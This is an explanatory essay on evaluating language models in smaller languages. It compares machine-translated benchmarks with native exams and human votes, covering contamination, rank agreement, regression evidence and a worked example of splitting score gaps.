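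Keeping half of a test hidden may also fail to protect it if models learn too much about the test from the public half. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied this in English with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. They wrote variants of half of the problems, with different details but the same logic, and mixed 500 of these into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Compared with training without the variants, this raised the scores of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 9.9 to 11.4 points on the other half, even though the models had seen neither those problems nor variants of them.

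For one of the three, Olmo 3 7B, part of the difference arose because the comparison model's score fell during training. Results on other tests also varied. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, variants barely helped and sometimes lowered scores. A test of separate facts, such as MultiLoKo, is probably safer than either, because learning about one Swedish radio station doesn't help a model answer the next question.

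### Writing new questions

Generated benchmarks have an advantage here because a tool such as YourBench can write a new version of a test for a few dollars, and a model can't have memorised questions written after its training. But it may have seen others that are nearly the same. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to those in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and found at least one for every task. Standard filters look for shared text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. New wording alone therefore gives little protection, and new topics should work better.

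Another problem arises if the model that writes or translates the test also wrote some of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a Greek model that its developers fine-tuned on maths solutions from a commercial model. They then used the same commercial model to translate the English maths test GSM8K into Greek. On 250 human-translated questions, the original Greek model scored 95.6% and a fine-tuned version scored 93.6%. On the machine-translated questions, the original scored 90.7% and the fine-tuned version scored 95.3%.

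The fine-tuned model had not seen these questions, but it had trained on Greek text in the same style. Searching for leaked questions would not reveal this advantage. The developers noticed it only because they had human translations for comparison.

### Using exams and texts newer than the model

The strongest defence is a test that didn't exist when the developers collected the training data. National exams provide one every year. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) transcribed all 46 maths questions from South Korea's 2026 university entrance exam, held in November 2025, within two hours of their release. Several GPT-5 models got full marks in some settings, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B got 95.7 out of 100. None of the models can have memorised the questions, though they may have learned from older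 exams with the same structure, as students do.

Comparing scores on old and new exams can also show how much exposure matters. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tests models on India's engineering entrance exam in Hindi and English. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 exam than on exams from 2019 to 2024, while open models scored about the same on both. Exposure could explain the drop, but the 2025 exam had only 190 questions, and a model that gets 80% right can score nearly 6 points higher or lower by chance on that many questions.

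*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) is the most recent comparison and includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. It compares models' results on Vietnam's 2025 and 2026 school-leaving exams, adjusting for how difficult each exam was for students. The models had a small advantage on the 2025 exams, but it was not distinguishable from zero.

This is mildly reassuring about current models, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. The adjustment uses the students' marks, and Nguyen and colleagues found that exam papers that are hard for students are not reliably hard for models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 also earned 97% of the available marks, so having seen a paper before could hardly have raised their scores. Local questions that current models often get wrong would test exposure better.

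A generated benchmark can reduce the risk that a model saw its questions in training by using recent source documents, but a translated benchmark can do so only if its English original is also new. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) lists several English tests that people keep up to date, such as LatestEval, which takes its questions from recent texts, and LiveCodeBench, which collects new programming problems. A similar Danish test could use newspaper articles from last month.

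A model can't know what happened after its training, so a test written from recent articles has to include them and becomes a test of reading instead of knowledge. Its topics also shift towards the news. Small languages may have too few new texts to write questions from, and a set that is new today will be old for the next generation of models.

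## Whether synthetic and native sets rank models alike

Faulty items, translated wording, foreign content, changed difficulty and earlier exposure can each make a model's score on a synthetic test differ from its score on a native one. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect the two scores to match, as they need to when someone is deciding whether a model knows enough to advise Danish citizens. To choose between several models, someone only needs both tests to rank them in the same order.

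Two tests can rank models in a similar order without measuring the same thing. A model with 70 billion parameters usually beats one with 1 billion on any test, so even tests on unrelated subjects will rank models of different sizes in much the same way. If a translated test measures something that a Danish exam also measures, its score should help predict the exam score even among models of the same size that read Danish equally well.

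### Seven native tests and translated MMLU

The most thorough comparison is *Gold vs. Translation*, in which Thellmann and colleagues studied proxy validity: whether a translated test leads to the same conclusions about models as a native test does. They ran 29 open models, with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, on DeepL translations of MMLU into five Nordic and Baltic languages. The same models took native tests in those languages, which gave seven pairings:

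| Native test | Questions | Need local knowledge (%) | Kendall's coefficient | Shared top 5 | Shared top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 545 | 14 | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 45 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 534 | 69 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 86 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95 | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
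| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 224 | 17 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 98 | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

The shares of questions needing local knowledge are based on GPT-5.2's labels. Native speakers also labelled 500 of the questions, and GPT-5.2 matched their majority label on 90.6% of these. Most of its mistakes were labelling neutral questions as local, so the shares may be slightly too high.

A coefficient of 0.89 means that the native and translated tests rank roughly 22 of the 406 pairs of models in opposite order, and 0.51 means roughly 100. Even two parts of one test don't agree perfectly. When Thellmann and colleagues ranked the models separately on equal numbers of culturally sensitive and neutral questions from translated MMLU, the coefficient was 0.91 to 0.94. The agreement between translated MMLU and the Swedish exams is almost that high.

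Whether translated MMLU can replace a native test can vary within a single language. Both Swedish rows use the same translation, so its quality can't explain why one coefficient is 0.89 and the other 0.51. The two Estonian rows also share a translation, but the lower coefficient comes from the smallest native test, on which a model's score can easily be six points off by chance. That may fully explain the gap between the Estonian coefficients.

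A native set that needs local knowledge can still rank models much as a translated set does. Almost all of the Norwegian quiz questions need such knowledge, yet translated MMLU ranks the models in a similar order.

The last two columns matter most for choosing the best model. The Swedish exams and translated MMLU had the same top five models, but their top threes shared only one, the lowest overlap possible for two groups of three drawn from the same five. Translated MMLU therefore narrowed the choice to the right five models but gave almost no guidance on which of them to pick.

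The native test may not be much better than the synthetic one at telling the best models apart. On 545 questions, chance can move a score of 85% by about three points in either direction, and the best models' scores are probably closer together than that.

### How much of the agreement size could explain

The 29 models fall into four size groups: up to 1.7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 billion, 15 to 32 billion, and 70 billion or more. Each group has seven or eight models, so 315 of the 406 pairs are between models from different groups.

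If the model from the larger size group always won on both tests, and the order within each group were pure chance, Kendall's coefficient would average about 315/406 ≈ 0.78. The translated test would still be useless for choosing between models of similar size. Five of the seven coefficients in the table are higher than this, but only by 0.04 to 0.11. Real models don't always rank by size, since a good recent model can beat an older one several times as large. Even so, a coefficient of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it seems that the translated test can rank models of similar size.

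Rankings can be less stable when models differ in something other than size. Thellmann and colleagues describe a study by Sander Bijl de Vroe and others that compared human and machine translations of the science test ARC into Finnish. Larger models beat smaller ones on both, but whether base or instruction-tuned models did better depended on the translation.

### Predicting a native score

To see what the translated score adds, Thellmann and colleagues fitted two formulas for each native test:

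1. native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score
2. the same formula, plus d × translated MMLU score

A computer chooses the numbers a, b, c and d that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores of the 29 models. This is a nested regression, meaning that the second formula contains the first. The reading score comes from Belebele in the same language. Each formula is judged by the share of variance it explains, which is 100% if it predicts every model's score exactly and 0% if it does no better than guessing the average for every model.

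On the Swedish exams, size and reading explained 85.6% of the variance. Adding translated MMLU raised this to 98.4%, a gain of 12.8 points (0.128), the largest of the seven:

| Native test | Size and reading (%) | With translated MMLU (%) | Gain (points) | Share of the remainder explained (%) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish exams | 85.6 | 98.4 | 12.8 | 89 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 89.0 | 96.5 | 7.6 | 69 | Robust |
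| Norwegian quizzes | 93.4 | 97.5 | 4.1 | 62 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 95.4 | 97.9 | 2.4 | 53 | Robust |
| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 81.8 | 87.7 | 5.9 | 32 | Marginal |
| Danish tests | 95.1 | 96.0 | 0.9 | 18 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 35.3 | 38.8 | 3.5 | 5 | Null |

The gain alone is a poor basis for comparing tests, because it can't exceed the share of variance that the first formula leaves unexplained. SwedishFacts has a larger gain than the Estonian school exams (3.5 points against 2.4), but size and reading left 65% of the variance unexplained on SwedishFacts and under 5% on the Estonian exams. The fifth column therefore divides each gain by that unexplained share, which gives the square of the partial correlation that the study reports.

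The first formula already includes a translated test, because Belebele is a human translation from English. Model size and Belebele predict scores on the Estonian school exams almost perfectly. The gains therefore measure only what a second translated test adds, which is less than translated tests can predict in total.

If two models have the same size and reading score but one scores 10 points higher on translated MMLU, the fitted values of d predict that it will also score about 10.6 points higher on the Swedish exams, 3.1 on the Danish tests and 1.4 on SwedishFacts.

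### Checks on the regression

Twenty-nine models are few for this method. When Thellmann and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the models, the gain on the Swedish exams was between 3.8 and 25.3 points in 95% of the runs. To check whether one developer's models produced the result, they also repeated the calculation 17 times on the original data, each time leaving out one family of models, such as all the Qwen models.

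The researchers called a result robust if it passed three checks: the gain was statistically significant, the range of resampled values of d excluded zero, and d remained positive and significant whichever model family they left out. Four native tests met this standard. The Danish result was no longer significant when they left out any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families, and the smaller Estonian result was no longer significant without Qwen. The gain on SwedishFacts was never significant.

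"Marginal" describes the evidence that a benchmark adds predictive information, not how closely its ranking agrees with another's. Translated MMLU predicted the models' ranking on the Danish tests fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.82, but most of that agreement could have been predicted from the models' size and their Danish reading scores.

English MMLU could be used instead of a translated version, and it needs no translation. Thellmann and colleagues therefore added each model's English score to the first formula. The translated score still improved the prediction significantly for every native test except SwedishFacts, including by 10.5 points on the Swedish exams. So the translated score provides information that the English score doesn't, but it is harder to say what that information is because English MMLU, translated MMLU and Belebele overlap so much.

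### The failure on SwedishFacts

Unlike the other native tests, SwedishFacts consists almost entirely of questions about Swedish people and events and requires the model to write an answer instead of choosing an option. Either difference could explain why translated MMLU predicts it so badly.

Thellmann and colleagues lean towards local content as the explanation. The Danish tests are multiple choice and almost as local, and translated MMLU added the least to them of the six multiple-choice tests. But it added a lot on the Swedish exams, where about 85% of the questions are on subjects MMLU also covers, mostly medicine, mathematics and physics.

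But the Norwegian quizzes are also very local, and translated MMLU still explained 62% of the remainder. In MultiLoKo, where both the local and the translated questions needed written answers, the 11 models had the same average ranking on both sets. This is some evidence that question format affects the rankings.

The published coefficients also imply that the models' scores vary only about a quarter as much on SwedishFacts as on the Swedish exams. One can work out this ratio because both regressions use the same Swedish MMLU and reading scores. A small model that can't recall a name may still recognise it among four options, but it gets nothing on an open question. If most of the models know few of the answers, their scores will be close together, and small differences will decide the ranking.

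A fairly easy way to separate the two explanations would be to add three wrong options to each SwedishFacts question and rerun the same 29 models. The format would be the main cause if the coefficient rose from 0.51 to around 0.8, and the Swedish content would be the main cause if it hardly moved.

### Human votes as the standard

All of these comparisons treat the native test as correct, but human preference is another possible standard. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

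Wu and colleagues ranked 30 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by their Elo ratings in five languages, as of December 2024. They then compared these rankings with the models' order on eight translated tests. In Chinese, they also used CMMLU, a native set of Chinese exam questions. Here are Spearman's coefficients for six of the nine tests:

| Test | Kind | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
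|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | Translated | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ARC (science) | Translated | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CMMLU | Native | 0.68 | – | – | – | – |
| Global MMLU | Translated | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| MMLU | Translated | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| XQuAD (reading) | Translated | 0.11 | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that translation isn't enough and that localised tests are crucial, because the Chinese exams matched the votes much better than translated MMLU did. That conclusion rests on one native test in one language. With 30 models, translated MMLU's coefficient of 0.47 has a margin of error from about 0.14 to 0.71, which includes the native test's 0.68, though the difference may be a little firmer than this suggests because the same models took both tests. Translated maths and science questions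 also matched the votes better than the native exams did, so by this standard the subject mattered more than whether the questions were translated.

Some of the native exams' advantage may come from models that are particularly good at Chinese. In the Arena ratings, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B is 61 points ahead of Meta's Llama 3 8B on Chinese requests and 96 points behind on French ones. A model trained on a lot of Chinese text will tend to do well both on Chinese exams and with Chinese voters, but its strength in Chinese will show less on questions about American law.

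User votes are also an imperfect standard, because a benchmark can match them without testing what users mostly ask for. Wu and colleagues had a model sort 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, and 30–45% were writing tasks, while only 3–7% were about mathematics. Yet the maths test, MGSM, matched the votes best in three of the five languages. Users can't be voting mainly on maths, so a more likely reason is that strong models are good at both maths and writing, and MGSM separates strong and weak models particularly well.

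Wu and colleagues suggest instead that poor translation affects reasoning less because reasoning depends less on language. Both explanations may be partly right, but Thellmann and colleagues point out that general model strength wasn't controlled for. A high correlation with votes therefore has the same weakness as a high correlation with a native exam.

### A more favourable verdict in 2024

Two years before *Gold vs. Translation*, Klaudia Thellmann and a different group of colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about translated tests. The 2024 study compared 17 open models' scores on its DeepL translations with Chatbot Arena ratings, which the researchers calculated from about 1.8 million votes. It concluded that translated tests can be a "reliable proxy for human preference". For translated MMLU, Spearman's coefficients were about twice those of Wu and colleagues:

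| Language | 2024 study, 17 models | Wu and colleagues, 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The researchers disagree partly because they were looking for different things. The 2024 study included no native tests, so "reliable" meant that the translated scores correlated with the votes about as well as the English scores did. Wu and colleagues had a native test, at least in Chinese, and judged which kind of test does better. Even a correlation coefficient of 0.8 would not have shown that translated MMLU was as good as a native exam.

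But the numbers differ too, and the choice of models probably matters most. The 17 models in the 2024 study range from several dated ones, such as Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, to Llama 3.1 70B. The newer and larger models among them tend to win on every measure. A third of the models used by Wu and colleagues have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and some are much more popular than their knowledge would suggest.

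Google's Gemma 2 2B is 59 points ahead of Microsoft's Phi-3 medium in the French ratings. Phi-3 medium is more than five times as large and had the highest English MMLU score of the mid-sized models in the 2024 study, so any MMLU ranking would almost certainly put it ahead of Gemma.

Translation quality is a less likely cause. The results table from Wu and colleagues includes two versions of MMLU, one with human translation or correction, and the coefficients for the two versions differ by less than 0.03 in every language. Chance may account for some of the difference between the studies, since their margins of error for French overlap slightly. The range is about 0.53 to 0.93 with 17 models and 0.04 to 0.66 with 30.

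The 2024 study also found a lower coefficient for MMLU in English (0.61) than in French, German or Spanish. Some of the models probably write poor French, which loses them votes and also lowers their scores on any French test. They are all fluent in English, so the votes there depend more on style. This explanation is more likely than translation making the test a better guide to what users like. If it is right, the high coefficients partly reflect each model's fluency in the language, which the Belebele score removes in *Gold vs. Translation*.

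Votes are also scarce in the languages where a standard would help most. The 2024 study had 1,035,743 votes in English and 50,419 in German, but only 256 in Estonian and 199 in Latvian. Even the 7,517 votes in Czech were enough to separate only nine ranks among the 17 models with reasonable confidence, which may be why the coefficient for translated MMLU there was 0.42. The study left out the smaller languages.

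### Translation quality as a stand-in

For most languages, neither native tests nor votes are available. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, count fewer than 30 languages that have a broad set of tests made without machine translation. They propose measuring how well a model translates into the language instead, which is much cheaper. Collections such as FLORES already contain human translations in about 200 languages, and software can score a model's translation against them.

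In one study, 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters translated English sentences, and seven automatic measures scored the translations. The study compared these scores with the models' results on nine multilingual benchmarks. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the three measures that use neural networks gave median correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. BLEU, a simpler measure, reached 0.79.

These correlations across languages within one model show that Phi-4 does better on the benchmarks in the languages it translates into well, but not whether the better of two translators into Danish is also the better model for Danish users. That would require comparing models within a single language, and the 14 models could provide a first, rough test.

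The highest correlations also have other possible explanations. The reading passages in Belebele come from FLORES, so part of the correlation of 0.94 between the two, over 115 languages, could come from the shared text. (Most correlations with Belebele are also high when the sentences come from other collections, so this can't be the main cause.)

For the commonsense test HellaSwag, the correlation is 0.97, but the non-English versions are machine translations. Machine translators tend to do badly in the same languages as Phi-4. Poor translation would lower Phi-4's HellaSwag scores in those languages and strengthen the correlation, even if Phi-4 understood the languages well.

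Some of the other figures are based on very few languages, in a few cases only three. With three data points, two unrelated variables show a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven.

The correlation was weakest with INCLUDE, the benchmark of native exams, at a median of 0.62. This fits the pattern in the Nordic and Baltic results, since translating a sentence takes no knowledge of a country's history or law. INCLUDE also has different questions in each language, and differences in their difficulty probably lower the correlation.

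Issaka and colleagues recommend translation quality only as a first screening, to find the languages in which a model probably works or fails before anyone pays for a proper test. A correlation across languages is the right kind of evidence for that purpose. A developer would still have to check that the model hadn't learned the test sentences in training, as Bloomz had learned those in FLORES.

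## What a gap in scores says about capability

A ranking helps people choose between models, but the developer of a single model usually wants to know what to fix. Suppose a model gets 76% on a Danish translation of an English test and 63% on a test that Danes wrote, so the native-synthetic gap is 13 points. The model may be bad at Danish, or it may know too little about Denmark, and these problems call for different training data. The native test may also be harder, in which case there may be nothing to fix.

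### Five explanations for the same gap

Each explanation predicts something that the two scores alone don't show:

| Explanation | What else should be true | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak command of Danish | The model does worse on the same questions in Danish than in English, and worse on native wording than on translated wording | The same questions in both languages, and native questions before and after a round trip through English |
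| Missing local knowledge | It also fails the Danish questions in English | The native questions in English translation |
| Knowledge that doesn't carry between languages | It can answer some questions only in Danish and others only in English | Its answers to each question in both languages |
| Memorised English questions | It does worse on new English questions of the same kind | Old and new English questions, both in Danish translation |
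| A difference between the tests | Other models have a similar gap, and Danes find their test harder than English speakers find theirs | Other models and people taking both tests |

Weak command of the language may not produce a gap in scores. If poor Danish lowers both scores by 8 points, the gap stays the same. Poor Danish widens the gap only if the model finds native wording harder than translated wording, for instance because the Danish question writers used idioms like *det øsede ned*, which translators tend to avoid. The round-trip test described earlier would show whether this is happening.

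Memorised questions raise only the translated score. Contamination tests often miss them, so new questions are a better check. If the model's translated score falls from 76% to 70% when the English questions are newly written, memory may account for up to 6 points of the gap. But some of the drop may be because the new questions are harder.

Several of the explanations can be true at once, so a developer has to estimate how much each contributes.

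### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A model answers 500 four-option questions from an English test and 500 that Danes wrote about Denmark. It answers both sets in both languages, the design that MultiLoKo used, and scores as follows (in %):

| Questions | Asked in English | Asked in Danish |
|---|---|---|
| English content | 84 | 76 |
| Danish content | 58 | 63 |

The raw gap is 76 − 63 = 13 points. The other two scores make it possible to split this into three parts:

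- The content difference in English is 84 − 58 = 26 points.
- The language cost on English content is 84 − 76 = 8 points.
- The gain from asking the Danish questions in Danish is 63 − 58 = 5 points.

When both sets are in English, the scores are 26 points apart, which is the content difference. Switching to Danish lowers the higher score by 8 points and raises the lower one by 5, halving the gap to 26 − 8 − 5 = 13 points.

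The model's weakness in Danish therefore makes the gap smaller. If the developer improved the model's Danish until it lost no points to the language, its translated score would rise to 84%. If its score on the Danish questions stayed the same, the gap would then grow from 13 to 21 points, even though the model had only improved.

With 500 questions in each set, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 19 points. If the model got 15% of the Danish questions right only in Danish and 10% right only in English, the interval for the 5-point gain runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

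Faulty translations also widen the gap. If 6% of the translated questions are faulty and the model gets 25% of these right by guessing, the formula for faulty items puts its accuracy on the sound questions at (76 − 0.06 × 25)/0.94 ≈ 79.3%. The gap is then 16.3 points, and the part attributed to language falls from 8 points to 4.7, so bad translation would account for about 40% of the apparent weakness in Danish.

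The Danish questions may also have faults. If 6% of them are equally faulty, the corrected native score is 65.4% and the gap is 13.8 points, close to the original gap. Auditing only the translated set could therefore make the measured gap less accurate.

### Whether the local questions are harder

We can't tell from the four scores what caused the 26-point content difference, the largest number in the example. The model may know much less about Denmark than about the subjects of the English test, or it may know both equally well and the Danes may have written harder questions. Either would produce the same table, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

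Testing people on the same questions can help show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. If English speakers averaged 70% on the English test and Danes 55% on the Danish one, much of the 26-point gap would probably come from the Danish test being harder. This is only a rough guide, because questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, as the Vietnamese exam papers showed.

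Another way is to compare the gap with those of other models on the same two tests. A gap of 13 points would be ordinary if ten similar models averaged 12, but if they averaged 3, this model would be unusually weak on Denmark. This comparison can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. If every model was trained on too little text about Denmark, they will all have large gaps, just as they would if the Danish questions were hard.

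Writing both sets under the same rules should reduce the problem. Hupkes and Bogoychev did this for MultiLoKo, including its English questions, and still suspected that some languages had easier questions than others.

### The language cost and native scores

The gap between a model's scores on English questions and on their translations would matter little if it were unrelated to the model's performance on native questions. Thellmann and colleagues have evidence on this from 29 models, because one version of their regression controlled for each model's English MMLU score. If two models have the same English score, the one with the higher Swedish score has the smaller gap.

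Their results imply that for two models with the same size, reading score and English MMLU score, a translated score 10 points higher goes with a native score that is higher by:

- 11.7 points on the Swedish exams
- 5.7 points on the Danish citizenship and residence tests
- 2.5 points on SwedishFacts

The SwedishFacts figure is small partly because scores on that test are close together. It is also uncertain, with resampled estimates ranging from 0.6 to 4.8 points.

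A model whose score drops less when a benchmark is translated tends to do better on native questions too, at least on exam subjects. Thellmann and colleagues warn that this drop doesn't isolate the effect of language. For example, a developer that collected a lot of Swedish text may have improved both the model's Swedish and its knowledge of Sweden.

### Knowing an answer in only one language

Models sometimes answer a question correctly in one language but not in another. Fabbri and colleagues describe a French question from MultiNRC in which OpenAI's o3 got the value of a coin wrong but got it right in the English translation. Most of the models they tested answered correctly in both languages only about half or fewer of the questions they got right in at least one. This share tended to be higher for the better models.

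The worked example has the same pattern, where the model got 37% of the Danish questions wrong in Danish but answered some of those, 10% of the full set, correctly in English. A developer might conclude that the model knew these answers but couldn't retrieve them when asked in Danish.

Guessing could produce much of this pattern. A model that knows about half of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 63% on four-option questions. When it guesses in both languages, it will be right in exactly one of them 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 37.5% of the time. Guessing on half of the questions would therefore make it right in only one language on about 19% of the test, compared with 25% in the example. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would show which answers are guesses.

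Fabbri and colleagues also left the questions in the original language and told the models to reason in English. Scores rose slightly on average, and the effect varied by model. The models gained much more, 19 points, when people translated the Spanish maths questions into English. The models may therefore have more trouble with the Spanish wording of those questions, or with what they associate with it, than with reasoning in Spanish. The comparison is loose, because the average for English reasoning presumably also covers wordplay, where reasoning in English helps little.

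### Native questions chosen because models failed them

MultiNRC's question writers tested each draft question on five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) and kept it only if at least three failed. In that testing, the five models could average at most 40% on the questions that were kept, however good they were. In the published results, nearly the same versions of these models average about 26%. A translated test usually has no such filter, so the gap between the two scores would be large even if the models knew French culture perfectly well.

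The effect can be strong. Suppose five models each get 70% of a writer's questions right and their mistakes are independent. At least three of them will fail on about 16% of the questions, and the five will average 36% on those. On a second attempt at the same questions, they would average 70% if the failures were bad luck and 36% if the failures were repeatable. Real models would presumably score somewhere in between.

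The filter could also have exaggerated the models' gains in English. If the selected questions depended on weaknesses specific to the five models, those five should have gained more from the English translations than the other nine. But they gained slightly less, with 18.1 points against 19.7 on Spanish maths and 11.8 against 13.0 on Chinese maths. Weaknesses specific to the five therefore can't explain the gains, though Spanish or Chinese wording that misleads every model still could.

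Filtering the translated test in the same way to make the comparison fair would leave it with a large share of faulty questions. Suppose that 6% of the translated questions are faulty, that five models each answer 25% of the faulty questions and 79% of the sound ones correctly, and that their mistakes are again independent. At least three models will then fail on 90% of the faulty questions but only 6% to 7% of the sound ones, so close to half of the questions that pass the filter will be faulty.

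The same thing can happen to native questions, so the review after filtering matters a great deal. In MultiNRC, one group of native speakers checked every question and its answer, and another confirmed that the models had failed. The refrigerator problem from Tijuana still passed review with a doubtful answer.

Scores on two native tests for the same country can differ widely because of the questions chosen. GPT-5 scored 34.9% in November 2025 on IndQA, which OpenAI had filtered for difficulty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 89.3% on MILU, the collection of Indian exam questions. Some of that difference comes from progress between the two models, but IndQA's filter and its long written answers probably account for much of it. The gap between translated and native scores for Hindi therefore depends on which native test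 one picks.

### Written answers and multiple choice

Answer format can create a gap by itself. In the worked example, both sets have four options, so a score of 63% corresponds to being able to answer (63 − 25)/75 ≈ 51% of the questions and guessing the rest. If the Danish questions required written answers instead, the model would score about 51%, and the gap would grow from 13 to 25 points with no change in the model's knowledge. The real effect is probably larger, because options also help a model pick out an answer it couldn't have produced.

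The comparison of SwedishFacts with translated MMLU has this problem. Using the same format for the translated set and the native set avoids it.

Written answers also need a judge. In MultiNRC, GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer matched the key and agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time. An error rate below 5% matters little when scores range from 8% to 49%, but it would matter a lot for a gap of two points.

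### Scores near the top of the scale

The best models now get almost everything right on some translated and native tests. Anthropic reported these scores in September 2026 (in %):

| Model | Global MMLU (translated, 42 languages) | MILU (Indian exams, 11 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

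The columns cover different languages, and MILU's 11 languages include English, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't measure the gap between native and synthetic benchmarks. The differences are also small, from −0.3 to +1.0 points.

A 0.4-point difference, like the one between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, is hard to interpret because two runs of essentially the same model differed by as much. In June, Anthropic reported 93.2% on Global MMLU for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 93.6% in September, even though its extra safeguards should lower its score if they have any effect. Each figure comes from a single run.

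Faulty questions can also change a score by as much as the gap between two scores. Removing the faulty questions from MILU raised three models' scores by about 1.5 points, and Anthropic published its scores before that cleaning. If Fable 5.1 gained as much from the cleaning, its MILU score would be higher than its Global MMLU score.

On a test where 6% of the questions are faulty and models guess a quarter of those correctly, even a perfect model would score only 95.5%. A model at 94% would be 1.5 points below that, and most of its errors would come from the faulty questions.

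When scores are close to 100%, it can help to compare error rates. Mythos 5 got 6.8% of Global MMLU wrong and 9.5% of INCLUDE, the set of regional exams in 44 languages. The difference is only 2.7 points, but the error rate is about 40% higher on the native exams. Faulty questions may cause some of these errors, so someone has to read the questions the model got wrong to tell how many reflect missing knowledge.

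Translated MMLU is still useful for comparing weaker models. Google DeepMind lists multilingual MMLU scores from 67.4% to 88.4% for six of its open Gemma models, a range wide enough to tell them apart.

### A gap of zero

Equal scores don't prove equal ability, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In another invented example, a model scores 70% on both a translated and a native test. A tenth of the translated questions are faulty, and the model guesses among four options on them, so its accuracy on the sound ones is (70 − 2.5)/0.9 = 75%. The native test consists of old exam papers that the model saw in training, and it would score 61% on new papers, so the real gap is 14 points.

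Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out when scores are averaged across languages, as they did for GPT-4o in MultiLoKo, or across subjects. A model may do better on translated science questions than on native ones, and worse on translated history questions, but still have an overall gap of zero.

Even without errors that cancel out, a small sample can't establish that two scores are equal. With 500 questions in each set and scores near 70%, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of almost 6 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 4,000 questions in each set. The largest native set that Thellmann and colleagues used, the Norwegian quizzes, has 3,600.

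### The case for translated sets

The strongest argument for a translated set is that it allows a controlled comparison. The content is the same in both languages, so the 8-point gap between 84% and 76% in the worked example can't come from a different choice of questions. A native test allows this only if someone translates it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began reporting a measure of this kind, the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages.

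One objection is that the control is imperfect, because faulty translations look like weak language skills, as they did for nearly half of the 8 points. The drop may also apply only to English content. In the example, switching to Danish lowered the score on English questions and raised it on Danish ones, and in MultiLoKo most models did better on local questions when asked in the local language. A developer who subtracted 8 points from every English score to predict the model's performance in Danish would underestimate its score on the Danish questions by 13 points.

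Despite this limit, the comparison has many uses. Algebra and programming are much the same in Danish and English, so a lower score in Danish on those subjects is good evidence that the model handles the language less well, provided that speakers have checked the translation. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* makes a similar distinction. Its evaluation suite includes translated tests of mathematics, science and code, but the team thinks that local knowledge, cultural context and tool use may need localised or native tests.

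### The case for native sets

A translated test covers only what the English test covers, so it will have no questions about Danish residence permits unless somebody adds them. Some native questions, such as the French riddles in MultiNRC, have no English equivalent. In that benchmark, 475 of the 1,055 questions (45%) are about wordplay or the rules of the language, and a developer who relied on translated tests would not learn how well a model answers them.

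Scores on native questions that can't be translated are the hardest to interpret. o3-pro scored 76% on French wordplay and 54% on Spanish wordplay. It may be worse at Spanish, or the Spanish riddles may be harder, and translating them can't settle the matter. Native tests also don't necessarily resemble what people use models for. For example, few Danes ask a chatbot for the answers to the citizenship test.

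Native questions may also add less to a ranking than their local content suggests. Thellmann and colleagues calculated the agreement between translated MMLU and each native test separately for questions that do and don't need local knowledge. Agreement was higher on the local questions for six of the seven native tests. On the Danish tests, Kendall's coefficient was 0.84 for the local questions and 0.66 for the neutral ones, but the second figure is very noisy because it comes from only about 30 questions.

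Which set is suitable depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question about the model | Suitable set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worse in Danish than in English on the same subjects? | A checked translation, taken in both languages | Faulty translations look like weak Danish |
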